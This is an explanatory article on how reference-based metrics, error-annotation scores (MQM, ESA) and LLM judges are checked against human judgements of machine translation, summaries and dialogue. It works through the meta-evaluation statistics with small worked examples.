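# How well reference-based metrics and error-density scores match human judgements of translations, summaries and dialogue written by language models

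## Three ways to score a generated text

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, evaluate generated text to find out whether a new version translates, summarises or converses better than the old one. They can compare the output with a text that a person wrote for the same purpose, count the errors in it, or ask people how good it is as a whole. These methods often give different results for the same text, so much of the research on evaluation is about when a comparison or an error count can replace a reader's opinion.

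Most of the vocabulary comes from machine translation. The *source* is the text to translate, and a *reference* is a translation of it used as a model answer. Traditionally, a professional translator writes the reference from scratch. WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, instead planned to use references that people made by correcting machine output or that software selected for its latest evaluation task.

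A *system* is whatever produced the outputs being evaluated. It is usually a model, but *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) also included human translators as systems, and annotators judged their translations blind alongside the mach translations. A *segment* is a piece of text that gets its own score. In WMT's data, a segment was one sentence until 2024 and is now a passage of several sentences. A system's score is usually the average of its segments' scores.

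### One sentence, three scores

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) trained their annotators on a short German sentence, "Der Hund ist rausgerannt". A perfect translation is "The dog ran outside", which serves as the reference here. The table below shows two faulty translations from their tutorial and adds an invented one that is correct but worded differently.

| Translation | Words that also occur in the reference | Error score | Overall rating (0–100) |
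|---|---|---|---|
| The dog walked outside. | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 (one minor error) | 80 |
| The dog stayed inside. | 2 of 4 (50%) | 5 (one major error) | 20 |
| The dog has run out. | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 | 100 |

Counting shared words is a simple version of a *reference-based metric*, an automatic score based on comparing an output with a human-written reference. Working metrics are more refined, and some compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* that a source has many valid translations, and that comparison favours those that happen to resemble the reference. The example here shows this problem, because the correct paraphrase scores lowest, below a sentence that says the opposite of what the dog did.

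An *error score* is the sum of penalties for the errors that someone has marked in the output, weighted by severity. The table uses common weights of one point for a minor error and five for a major one. An *error density* is the error score per unit of text, such as 1,000 words. The density is "raw" if nobody has adjusted it to fit human ratings.

An *overall rating*, or holistic judgement, is a person's single judgement of the whole output, given on a scale or as a preference between outputs. The tutorial prescribes the ratings of 80 and 20. The 100 applies if the reader does not object to the paraphrase.

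Error scores and ratings can rank translations differently, although they agree in the table. In the tutorial, one translation reads "The walked outside", which leaves out the word "dog". Annotators have to mark one major error and set the rating to 5, so this translation has the same error score as "The dog stayed inside" but a much lower rating. The tutorial also includes a stilted translation of a different sentence that has no errors to mark. Its error score is therefore zero, but Kocmi and colleagues want it rated at about 70.

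A *reference-free metric* is a program that scores an output without a reference, usually from the source and the output alone. In translation, this is also called quality estimation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!", which it scores at 25%. A reference-free metric has to reach that low score from those two sentences, while a reference-based metric could compare the translation with "We don't speak Italian".

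### What the annotators do

"Human judgement" covers several procedures that produce different kinds of number. The simplest is *direct assessment*, in which a person rates each output on a scale from 0 to 100. Graham and colleagues showed crowd workers one translation per screen with an unnumbered slider. To rate adequacy, workers saw the reference in grey above the translation in black and marked how far they agreed that the black text adequately expressed the meaning of the grey text. To rate fluency, they saw only the translation. They could not revise earlier ratings.

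Some workers are strict and others generous, so Graham and colleagues standardised the scores. If a worker's scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a raw score $x$ becomes

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

and a system's score is the average of its $z$ values. A system at 0.2 did about a fifth of a standard deviation better than its raters' usual mark. An adequacy rating of this kind depends on the reference even though a person gives it, because the worker never sees the source. WMT has also run a version for translations out of English in which researchers and translators judge against the source itself.

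A *Likert scale* has a small number of steps, usually with descriptions. Freitag and colleagues used seven, from 0 to 6. A 6 means the meaning and grammar are perfect, a 4 means most of the meaning is kept with a few grammar mistakes, a 2 means significant parts are missing, and a 0 means nearly all the information is lost. The odd numbers have no descriptions and are for cases in between. The rater sees each source segment next to its translation, can scroll through the rest of the document, and picks a whole number. Researchers then average the numbers, which treats the distance from 0 to 2 as equal to the distance from 4 to 6, although the descriptions don't guarantee that it is.

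In a *pairwise preference*, the rater sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one or, if allowed, declares a tie, without rating the size of the difference. A system's score is its share of wins, or an estimate of its strength from a statistical model like those used to rate chess players. Evaluators need such a model when the systems have not all been compared with the same opponents, since a system compared mostly with strong ones would otherwise score too low.

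*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes comparison as the dominant method outside translation. One of its examples is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between the outputs of two models. WMT also ranked translation systems by comparison from 2008 to 2016. A preference doesn't record how much better the preferred output is. "The dog has run out" beats both "The dog walked outside" and "The dog stayed inside", and a tally of wins gives the two victories equal weight.

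In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), the score is calculated from the errors an annotator marks. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a professional translator highlights every error and gives it a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, while a minor error is noticeable but does neither. A neutral mark records a preference and does not affect the score. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment. If a segment is too garbled to tell the errors apart, they mark all of it as a "non-translation".

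A formula then converts the marks into an error score, which Freitag and colleagues averaged over three annotators. The score depends heavily on what the annotator counts as one error. The guidelines ask for a separate mark on each mistranslated word, so an annotator who counted "stayed" and "inside" as two mistranslations would give 10 points where the table has 5. The sign of the score also varies. WMT (2025) subtracts the penalties from zero, so a higher score means a better translation.

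Kocmi and colleagues introduced *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), which has no error categories and lets the annotator choose the score. The annotator marks spans as minor or major errors, with a special tag for anything missing, and then moves a slider between 0 and 100. Labels at 0, 33, 66 and 100 describe how much of the meaning is preserved and how good the grammar is. Kocmi and colleagues intended the marking to prime the annotator, who sees all the errors when choosing the score but can weigh them freely. The annotator can therefore give a 70 to the stilted translation even though it has no errors.

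ESA data therefore contain two possible scores for each segment, one that the annotator chose and one that a researcher can compute from the marked spans, as in MQM. Unless a study specifies otherwise, "ESA score" means the annotator's overall rating, given just after looking for errors, whereas an MQM score is calculated from the errors.

Zouhar and colleagues have since modified the procedure into contrastive ESA, in which the annotator sees several translations of the same document side by side and scores each in steps of five points. The score descriptions are also more practical. For instance, a score between 45 and 60 means that the text is usable only after substantial revision. WMT adopted this version for 2026, with three outputs shown at once.

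A large language model (LLM) can take the annotator's place in any of these procedures. An *LLM judge* is a model prompted to score or compare outputs. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which describes the model as an expert, impartial evaluator and instructs it to pick the better of two translations of the same source, ignoring their order and length. That judge works without a reference and returns a preference. With a different prompt, the same model could compare an output with a reference, list the output's errors or rate it from 0 to 100.

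### How many good answers there are

Methods that suit translation may not suit other tasks, because some inputs allow more good answers than others. Freitag and colleagues describe the set of correct translations as large and usually unknown, and a reference is one member of that set. But the source text determines what a translation has to mean. Good translations of the German sentence all describe a dog running off, however they phrase it.

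Good summaries of the same text can differ more than good translations can. Suppose a newspaper gives half a page to the dog's escape, the traffic it held up and the fine its owner had to pay. One good two-sentence summary might lead with the traffic and another with the fine, and the two could have few facts or words in common. A good summary may therefore have low similarity to the reference because its writer chose different content. Annotators can still check the summary against the article and mark false statements as errors. Omissions are harder to judge than in a translation, where leaving out the dog would be a mistake. A summary has to leave things out, so annotators must decide which omissions matter.

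In dialogue, good replies can differ in content as well as wording. If a neighbour mentions that the dog ran outside, it is sensible to ask which way it went or to offer to fetch the lead. These replies have little in common, so similarity to the one a person wrote as the reference is weak evidence of quality. There is often no source text to check a reply against, so anyone counting errors has to judge it by the conversation so far, general knowledge and some idea of what a reasonable person would say next. Raters can still give overall ratings, but they may well differ on whether a curious reply is better than a helpful one.

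### What it means for a score to agree with people

Whether a score agrees with human judgement depends on the kind of text and on which outputs the score has to tell apart. Separating "The dog stayed inside" from "The dog walked outside" is easier than choosing between two fluent translations by strong models, and a score that succeeds at the first task may fail at the second.

How well a metric matches human judgement also depends on the level of comparison. *Segment-level* evaluation tests whether the metric gives higher scores to better individual outputs, while *system-level* evaluation tests whether it gives a higher score to the better model over a whole test set. A metric that makes large but random mistakes on single sentences can still rank models correctly, since the mistakes tend to cancel in the average, but a consistent bias does not cancel. If a metric undervalues paraphrase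 and one model paraphrases more than its rivals, that model will be underrated relative to them however large the test set is.

Finally, a metric is always compared with a particular kind of human judgement. In the evaluation that Lavie and colleagues report, annotators used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two, so metrics were compared with scores that people chose for translations into Czech, but with scores calculated by a formula for translations into Korean. An automatic error count is built like an MQM score, so close agreement between them would not show that readers prefer texts with fewer errors. Human scores also contain mistakes, so when a metric and a rater disagree about a translation, the rater may be the one who overlooked an error.

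## How agreement with human judgement is measured, and how far people agree with each other

A study that checks a metric against human judgements is called a *meta-evaluation*. It needs human and metric scores for the same outputs, and a statistic for how well they match. A metric can rank near the top under one statistic and in the lower half under another on the same data.

### Correlation across systems

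Suppose people give translation systems A, B and C average ratings of 80, 78 and 60, while a metric scores them 0.70, 0.72 and 0.40. *Pearson correlation* measures how close such pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line. If system $i$ has human score $h_i$ and metric score $m_i$, and a bar marks an average over systems, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \; \sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

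The correlation $r$ is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Here $r$ is 3.907/3.949, or about 0.99.

Despite its correlation of 0.99, the metric ranks B above A, while people rank A above B, so a developer using it to choose between the two would pick the wrong one. The correlation is high because C is far below the others on both scales and alone contributes two thirds of the numerator. Without C, the correlation is −1, which only means that the order is wrong, since a correlation calculated from two systems is almost always 1 or −1.

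Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found the same thing in real data from WMT's 2019 evaluation. YiSi-2, a reference-free metric that compares numerical representations of the source and the translation, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings of 22 English–German systems. Two of those systems were much worse than the rest, and without them the correlation fell to −0.01. BLEU, an old and very widely used metric, counts the short word sequences an output shares with the reference. Its correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81, while that of YiSi-1, a stronger metric, fell only from 0.99 to 0.92. Including the two bad systems had therefore hidden most of the difference between a good metric and a mediocre one.

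Leaving out outliers can hide a metric's worst mistake, though. In the Gujarati–English data, YiSi-2's correlation with human scores rose from −0.57 to 0.82 when the researchers dropped one bad system that the metric had scored highly. Mathur and colleagues therefore chose outliers by their human scores alone, and it makes sense to report the correlation both with and without them.

### Agreement on pairs of systems

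People mostly use a metric to choose between two systems, so another approach is to calculate *pairwise accuracy*, the share of system pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order. In the example, the orders match for A and C and for B and C but not for A and B, so pairwise accuracy is 2/3. *Kendall's tau* is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, or (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. If there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so the two statistics rank metrics identically.

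WMT's main system-level statistic was a rank correlation until 2013, Pearson correlation from 2014, pairwise accuracy from 2021 and *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA) from 2024 (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*). Agreement figures from different years are therefore often not comparable.

Pairwise accuracy limits the influence of outliers, but it treats every misordered pair as equally serious. If A's two-point lead over B could easily be chance, the metric loses as much for reversing it as it would for putting C first. SPA takes account of how sure the human ratings and the metric are about each pair. For systems $i$ and $j$, Thompson and colleagues run a permutation test. They randomly swap the two systems' scores on individual segments, recompute the difference between the averages, and repeat this 1,000 times.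 The p-value is the share of these shuffles that favour $i$ at least as much as the real data do. A value near 0 is strong evidence that $i$ is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that $j$ is better, and 0.5 means that the scores don't separate them. With $N$ systems, and $p^h_{ij}$ and $p^m_{ij}$ for the p-values from the human and metric scores,

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

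The table below works this out for the three systems, using invented p-values.

| Pair | Human p-value | Metric p-value | One minus the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A and C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| B and C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The average is 0.90. The metric loses little on the first pair because neither the ratings nor the metric clearly separates A from B. If the p-values for that pair were 0.01 and 0.99, the pair would contribute only 0.02, and SPA would drop to 0.67, the same as the pairwise accuracy.

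SPA also distinguishes between metrics better than pairwise accuracy does. The 14 English–German systems of 2022 form 91 pairs. On these pairs, the 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared had only 11 different pairwise accuracies, but each had a different SPA value. Of the 210 comparisons between two metrics, 163 were statistically significant under SPA and 108 under pairwise accuracy.

A metric gets full marks only if its results are as uncertain as the human ratings, and that uncertainty depends partly on how many segments people rated. If the budget only covers a few ratings, the human p-values will often be near 0.5, and a precise metric that identifies the better system with high confidence will lose points for that confidence.

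### Comparing translations of the same source

To measure agreement on individual outputs, researchers compare translations only with other translations of the same source. A single Pearson correlation across every translation of every segment can be high just because a metric detects which sources are harder to translate. Say two translations of an easy sentence have human ratings of 95 and 90, and two translations of a hard one have 60 and 50. A program that reads only the source could give 0.9 to both translations of the easy sentence and 0.5 to both translations of the hard one. Its pooled correlation with the ratings would be 0.98, although it can't tell which translation of either sentence is better.

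A program of this kind can test the statistic. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, introduced *sentinel metrics* for this purpose. WMT's 2024 data includes three, each trained to predict human scores from only the source, only the reference, or only the translation. A sentinel can't properly judge whether a translation is accurate, so if it ranks high, the statistic is rewarding something other than the ability to judge accuracy.

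In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) ranked 26 metrics on the English–German part of those data. Under pooled Pearson correlation, the source-only sentinel came 13th with 0.26 and the reference-only sentinel came 15th with 0.25, both well ahead of BLEU at 0.15. Both sentinels give every translation of the same source the same score, so their correlation was zero when they were compared only within each source.

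Perrella and colleagues concluded that WMT's procedure at the time favoured metrics trained to imitate human ratings and metrics with continuous scores. They also said the best metrics might be relying on spurious patterns in their training data. For example, a trained metric might have learned that translations of long sources usually get low ratings, which would improve its pooled correlation without helping anyone choose between translations of the same source.

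### Ties between translations

Ties are rare between systems but common between individual translations. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) counted them in WMT's 2022 MQM data. In English–German, 53% of pairs of translations of the same source had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Older versions of Kendall's tau ignored these pairs or gave metrics no credit for predicting the ties.

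Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six translations whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which is right for 14 of the 15 pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which invents an order for the six tied pairs and is right for only nine. Three versions of tau that WMT had used gave the second metric a perfect score. In the statistic that Deutsch and colleagues propose, a correctly predicted tie counts as a correct answer:

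$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \text{pairs correctly tied}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The two metrics then get 0.93 and 0.60.

Many metrics produce scores with several decimal places, so they almost never predict an exact tie. COMET-22, a trained metric, predicted ties for 1.3% of the English–German pairs, compared with about 70% for an LLM judge based on GPT-4. *Tie calibration* compensates for this by treating small differences in a metric's scores as ties. It tries every threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

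In the dog example from the previous section, "The dog ran outside" and "The dog has run out" have no errors, and "The dog stayed inside" has an error score of 5. Suppose a metric gives these translations 0.91, 0.89 and 0.60. If every difference in score counts, the metric is right on two of the three pairs and wrong on the first two translations, which people rated equally. If differences of up to 0.02 count as ties, it is right on all three. A threshold of 0.30 would also tie the second and third translations and lower accuracy to two thirds again, so calibration picks 0.02.

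The threshold is fitted to the same data used to rank the metrics. Deutsch and colleagues defend this as the fairest way to compare metrics that predict ties with those that don't, but the threshold may not carry over to new data. For the metric BLEURT-20, using a threshold fitted to another year's data changed accuracy by only about 2% for English–German, but the threshold did not transfer well for Chinese–English, where the share of ties nearly doubled between the two years.

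These accuracies can also look more impressive than they are. On the 2022 English–German data, the best metric reached 0.605, but a dummy metric that called every pair a tie reached 0.534. On the 2024 English–Spanish data, where a large share of translations had perfect human scores, all 26 metrics scored between 0.680 and 0.689, while a metric that called every pair a tie would score 0.68.

### Giving large differences more weight

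Accuracy with ties also counts trivial and serious differences equally. This helped the sentinel given only the translation, which could probably detect clumsy wording and bad punctuation but not mistranslations. It ranked sixth of 26 in DiIanni and Deutsch's English–German comparison, ahead of COMET-22, which also uses the reference.

Their alternative is *Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP). For every two translations of the same source, it takes the difference between their human scores and the difference between their metric scores. It then pools these differences from all sources and computes one Pearson correlation. Each pair goes in twice, once in each direction, so the differences average zero and the formula simplifies to

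$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum d^h d^m}{\sqrt{\sum (d^h)^2 \; \sum (d^m)^2}}$$

where $d^h$ and $d^m$ are the human and metric differences for a pair.

For example, two sources might have two translations each, with human scores that differ by 2 points for one source and 40 points for the other. A metric whose scores differ by −0.01 and 0.30 misranks the first pair, where the difference is trivial, but correctly ranks the second, where it matters. Its PDP is 0.997. A metric with differences of 0.01 and −0.30 makes the opposite mistake and has a PDP of −0.997. Both metrics have a pairwise accuracy of one half.

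DiIanni and Deutsch tested this on real data by constructing artificial metrics that each detect one category of error perfectly and nothing else. The punctuation metric had the third-highest accuracy of 23 such metrics because annotators had marked 1,884 punctuation errors, but its PDP was only 0.04 because each error lowered the score by just 0.14 points on average. Annotators had marked 39 "non-translations", each of which lowered the score by 25 points, and the metric for this category had almost the lowest accuracy and the second-highest PDP.

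Under PDP, the translation-only sentinel dropped from 6th to 16th in English–German and from 12th to 21st in Japanese–Chinese, but rose from 10th to 7th in English–Spanish. DiIanni and Deutsch put less trust in the English–Spanish result because many of the translations were tied. A single extreme score can also distort PDP, as it can any Pearson correlation.

*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reports that WMT's 2026 evaluation ranked metrics by the average of two measures, a "screen-based" PDP for segments and a "source-based" SPA for systems. The term "screen-based" suggests that the PDP compares translations that an annotator scored on the same screen, which would prevent one annotator's strictness from being mistaken for a difference in quality.

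### How little a dozen systems can show

A system-level correlation has only as many data points as there are systems, and Mathur and colleagues put the usual number at 10 to 15 per language pair. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval of a Pearson correlation $r$ from $N$ systems is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-3}}\right)$$

For an observed correlation of 0.90, this gives the following intervals.

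| Number of systems | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| 22 | 0.77 to 0.96 |

With 12 systems, a measured correlation of 0.90 could come from a mediocre metric or an excellent one. The approximation assumes independent systems and roughly normal scores. Real systems often share a design or training data, and outliers are common, so the true uncertainty may well be larger. The same arithmetic applies to summarisation and dialogue studies with a dozen systems. Collecting more ratings per system makes each system's average more precise but doesn't add data points to the correlation.

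This uncertainty probably explains a result from WMT's 2019 evaluation that seemed to show metrics failing on good translations. For seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation between metrics and human ratings shrank as the organisers restricted the comparison to the best systems, and with only four systems left it was sometimes negative. Mathur and colleagues computed the correlation for every run of four neighbouring systems in the human ranking, from worst to best. It varied widely throughout the ranking and showed no consistent trend with quality. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Groups of four similar systems are too small to give a reliable correlation, and the differences between their human ratings may be due to chance.

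Thompson and colleagues found that SPA works somewhat better than pairwise accuracy with small samples. When they removed systems at random, the ranking of metrics changed less under SPA in all six datasets they tested. But a more stable ranking is not evidence of how a metric would perform on kinds of system that nobody has rated.

### The human ceiling

Even a perfect metric wouldn't agree perfectly with human ratings, because the ratings contain errors. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) therefore recommends publishing an estimate of the highest accuracy a metric could reach on a given set of ratings. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether a pairwise accuracy of 90% leaves room for improvement.

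A good metric can agree with one group of raters more closely than a second group does, so the agreement between the groups is not a ceiling for metrics. Suppose two groups rate the same translations, each group's scores are the true quality plus random error of the same size, and the scores correlate at 0.64. A metric that measured true quality exactly would correlate with either group at the square root of 0.64, which is 0.80. This correlation is higher because only one group's errors reduce it, while both groups' errors reduce the correlation between the groups. A metric can therefore predict one group's scores better than the other group does without using any information that the raters collectively lack.

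Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, ranked groups of human raters alongside metrics. They used seven WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024 for which several groups had rated the same translations, and made sure that no rater belonged to more than one group. They took one group's MQM scores as the standard and measured how well the other groups and the metrics agreed with it, using SPA and accuracy with tie calibration.

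Additional groups of MQM annotators consistently ranked highest only on the 2020 data. On later test sets, metrics often matched or beat them. For English–German in 2023, the best metric had a segment accuracy of 62.5%. The three other MQM groups had between 46.7% and 58.4%, and two ESA groups had 46.7% and 49.7%. People did better under SPA, where two of those MQM groups shared the top rank with several metrics. On the 2024 English–Spanish data, however, a reference-free metric had an SPA of 86.1, compared with 80.1 for the ESA annotators.

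Proietti and colleagues consider it premature to conclude that metrics now evaluate as well as people, partly because human raters give scores in steps, while the accuracy measure favours continuous scores. DiIanni and Deutsch's results fit this explanation. On WMT's 2023 English–German data, two further rounds of human annotation ranked fifth and eighth under accuracy with ties but first and second under PDP. Whether metrics appear to match people therefore depends on the statistic. The higher ranks under PDP aren't independent evidence that people evaluate better, because DiIanni and Deutsch assume that they do and count the high rank of human annotators in PDP's favour.

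Other objections concern the data. The 2023 English–German comparison covers only 145 segments, and most of the human groups did no better than BLEU on it under SPA, which suggests careless annotation or too small a sample. The translations may also have been too easy to judge. In the English–Spanish data, the sentinel given only the translation matched the ESA annotators under SPA and beat them on segment accuracy. If a program can do this well without the source, the remaining differences between translations may be mostly in fluency, in which case the test is a poor measure of how well metrics detect mistranslations.

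A metric can also agree with raters and still be wrong. One trained on MQM scores may have learned the habits of MQM annotators, including their mistakes, and Proietti and colleagues mention a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement because its developers had fitted it to the same raters who produced the standard. The results do suggest that, on recent WMT data, a good metric often predicts one group's MQM scores about as well as another group of people does. That is useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a second round of annotation, but it doesn't show that the metric would detect errors the annotators overlooked.

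Individual raters can be noisy, as figures from Tencent's Hunyuan team show. Ten annotators who had studied English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Translation experts then revised these scores and averaged them to produce a standard. On average, the annotators agreed with this standard about which translation was better in only 54.7% of pairs, and the best of them in 61.3%, even though their own scores had gone into it. Tencent's LLM judge reached 59.9%, which was better than seven of the ten. The team also reports that the judge's scores varied by just 3.3 points over ten runs, but this isn't comparable with the annotators' 15.6 points because it measures how consistently one program repeats its scores, which can still be wrong, rather than how much ten people disagree.

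### Getting raters to agree more

Better human scores would raise the ceiling on how closely metrics can match them. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that getting better scores takes skilled linguists as well as better procedures. Google researchers have proposed a second pass in which a rater corrects, deletes or adds to the errors marked by an earlier rater or a program (Slator, *Google Translation Evaluation 2025*). This catches oversights, but two raters who start from the same marks are no longer independent, so their agreement would be a poor estimate of the ceiling.

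Contrastive ESA, the side-by-side procedure, is another attempt to improve agreement. Zouhar and colleagues tested it on English–Japanese translations of 97 segments from news articles, social media posts and videos, produced by nine machine systems and a professional translator. Professional translators scored the outputs with one, two, three or four on the screen at a time. Two sets of annotators completed the whole task independently, and some translations appeared twice to check whether individual annotators also agreed with themselves. The disagreement figures in the table are average absolute differences on the 100-point scale.

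| Outputs shown together | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement with own earlier score | Error spans marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

When annotators saw three translations side by side instead of one, they needed 31% less time, and the disagreement between them fell by 3 points. The 99% confidence intervals of the two disagreement figures, each about one point either way, don't overlap. However, annotators did not become more consistent with themselves. They also marked fewer errors, although one argument for the side-by-side layout was that finding a mistake in one translation would help them spot it in another. They may have reached similar scores by comparing the translations with each other and spent less effort checking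 each against the source.

The one-output condition already had the new instructions and scoring steps, so it differs from the older ESA. Zouhar and colleagues compared the two directly in a smaller trial with other annotators. The new version reduced disagreement between annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points but took slightly longer, at 167 seconds per segment instead of 151. The time saving therefore comes from showing outputs together, while both changes improve agreement.

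When translations were scored side by side, a decent one scored lower next to an excellent one, but only by about half a point on average. The researchers shuffled the outputs to spread this effect over all systems. A translation's position on the screen made very little difference to its score.

The ranking changed with the layout. The human translation came fifth, with an average of 75.5, when annotators saw one output at a time, and third, with 81.3, when they saw three. This may be chance, because third, fourth and fifth place were only one point apart in the one-output condition, but the human translation also came third when annotators saw four outputs. In all, four of the 45 system pairs changed order between the one-output and three-output layouts. A metric that exactly reproduced one of these two rankings would therefore have a pairwise accuracy of 91% against the other, even though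 both layouts used the same translations, the same instructions and professional annotators.

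## What comparison with a reference can and cannot detect

A reference-based metric penalises a mistake only if the mistake makes the output less similar to the reference, as the metric measures similarity. Suppose the reference is "The committee did not approve the plan on Tuesday." Candidate A, "The committee did approve the plan on Tuesday", drops the word "not" and is false. Candidate B, "On Tuesday the panel turned the plan down", is correct but worded differently.

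The reference has nine words and each candidate has eight. All eight words of A occur in the reference, so its *precision*, the share of the candidate's words that match, is 8/8. Its *recall*, the share of the reference's words that match, is 8/9. Five words of B match ("on", "Tuesday", "plan" and "the" twice), so its precision is 5/8 and its recall is 5/9. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.94 for A, the false sentence, and 0.59 for B, the correct one.

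### Counting shared words and characters

BLEU is based on precision, but it also counts longer *n-grams*, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and each n-gram in the reference can match only once. If the output has $c$ words and the reference has $r$,

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

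BP is the *brevity penalty*, which stops an output from scoring well just because it is short. Candidate A has precisions of 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5 and a brevity penalty of 0.88, so its BLEU is 0.61. Candidate B shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is zero. In practice, software adds up the counts over a whole test set before calculating BLEU, and replaces zeros with small values when scoring single sentences.

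ROUGE, the usual overlap metric for summaries, measures recall instead. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defines several versions, including

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2, because the only word pair that either shares with the reference is "the gunman". ROUGE-L scores the accurate sentence higher, at 0.75, but still gives 0.5 to the one that reverses who killed whom.

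chrF counts sequences of characters, usually from one to six characters long, and ignores spaces. It averages the precision over the six lengths to get $P$, does the same with recall to get $R$, and combines the two:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

With the usual setting of $\beta = 2$, recall counts more than precision. Character matching gives partial credit for related forms such as "approve" and "approved", which helps in languages with many word endings.

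| Metric | Candidate A (false) | Candidate B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on single words | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L (recall) | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.36 |

All of these metrics rank the false sentence first. The gap is wider for metrics that compare longer sequences, because B changes the word order as well as the words.

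### Matching words by meaning

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare words by their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents each word in its context. Words with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. BERTScore pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word of the output, and averages the similarities to get recall. Precision works the other way round. Let the $n$ words of the reference have embeddings $\mathbf{u}_1,\dots,\mathbf{u}_n$ and the $m$ words of the output $\mathbf{v}_1,\dots,\mathbf{v}_m$, all scaled to length 1. The product of two embeddings is then their cosine similarity, and

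$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This raises the score of candidate B, because "panel" now gets credit for resembling "committee". Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars", and embeddings are meant to correct such mistakes.

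They help much less with candidate A. If each of its eight words has a similarity of 1 to its counterpart in the reference, and the closest match for the missing "not" has a similarity of 0.5, recall is 8.5/9 and F is 0.97. Candidate B could reach that score only if "panel", "turned" and "down" matched the reference almost as well as identical words do. In practice A would score somewhat lower, because dropping "not" also changes the context, and therefore the embeddings, of the words around it.

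BERTScore can give rare words more weight, but this would probably make the problem worse. The weight of a word is minus the logarithm of the share of references that contain it. If one reference in ten contains "not" and one in a hundred contains "Tuesday", "not" has a weight of 2.3 and "Tuesday" has 4.6. Leaving out the day would then lower the score twice as much as reversing the committee's decision.

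### Learning from past ratings

A metric could instead learn from human ratings which differences matter. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, use a multilingual language model to convert the source, the output and the reference separately into embeddings, and average the words of each text into a single vector. These vectors, $s$, $h$ and $r$, go into a longer one,

$$x = [\,h;\; r;\; h\odot s;\; h\odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

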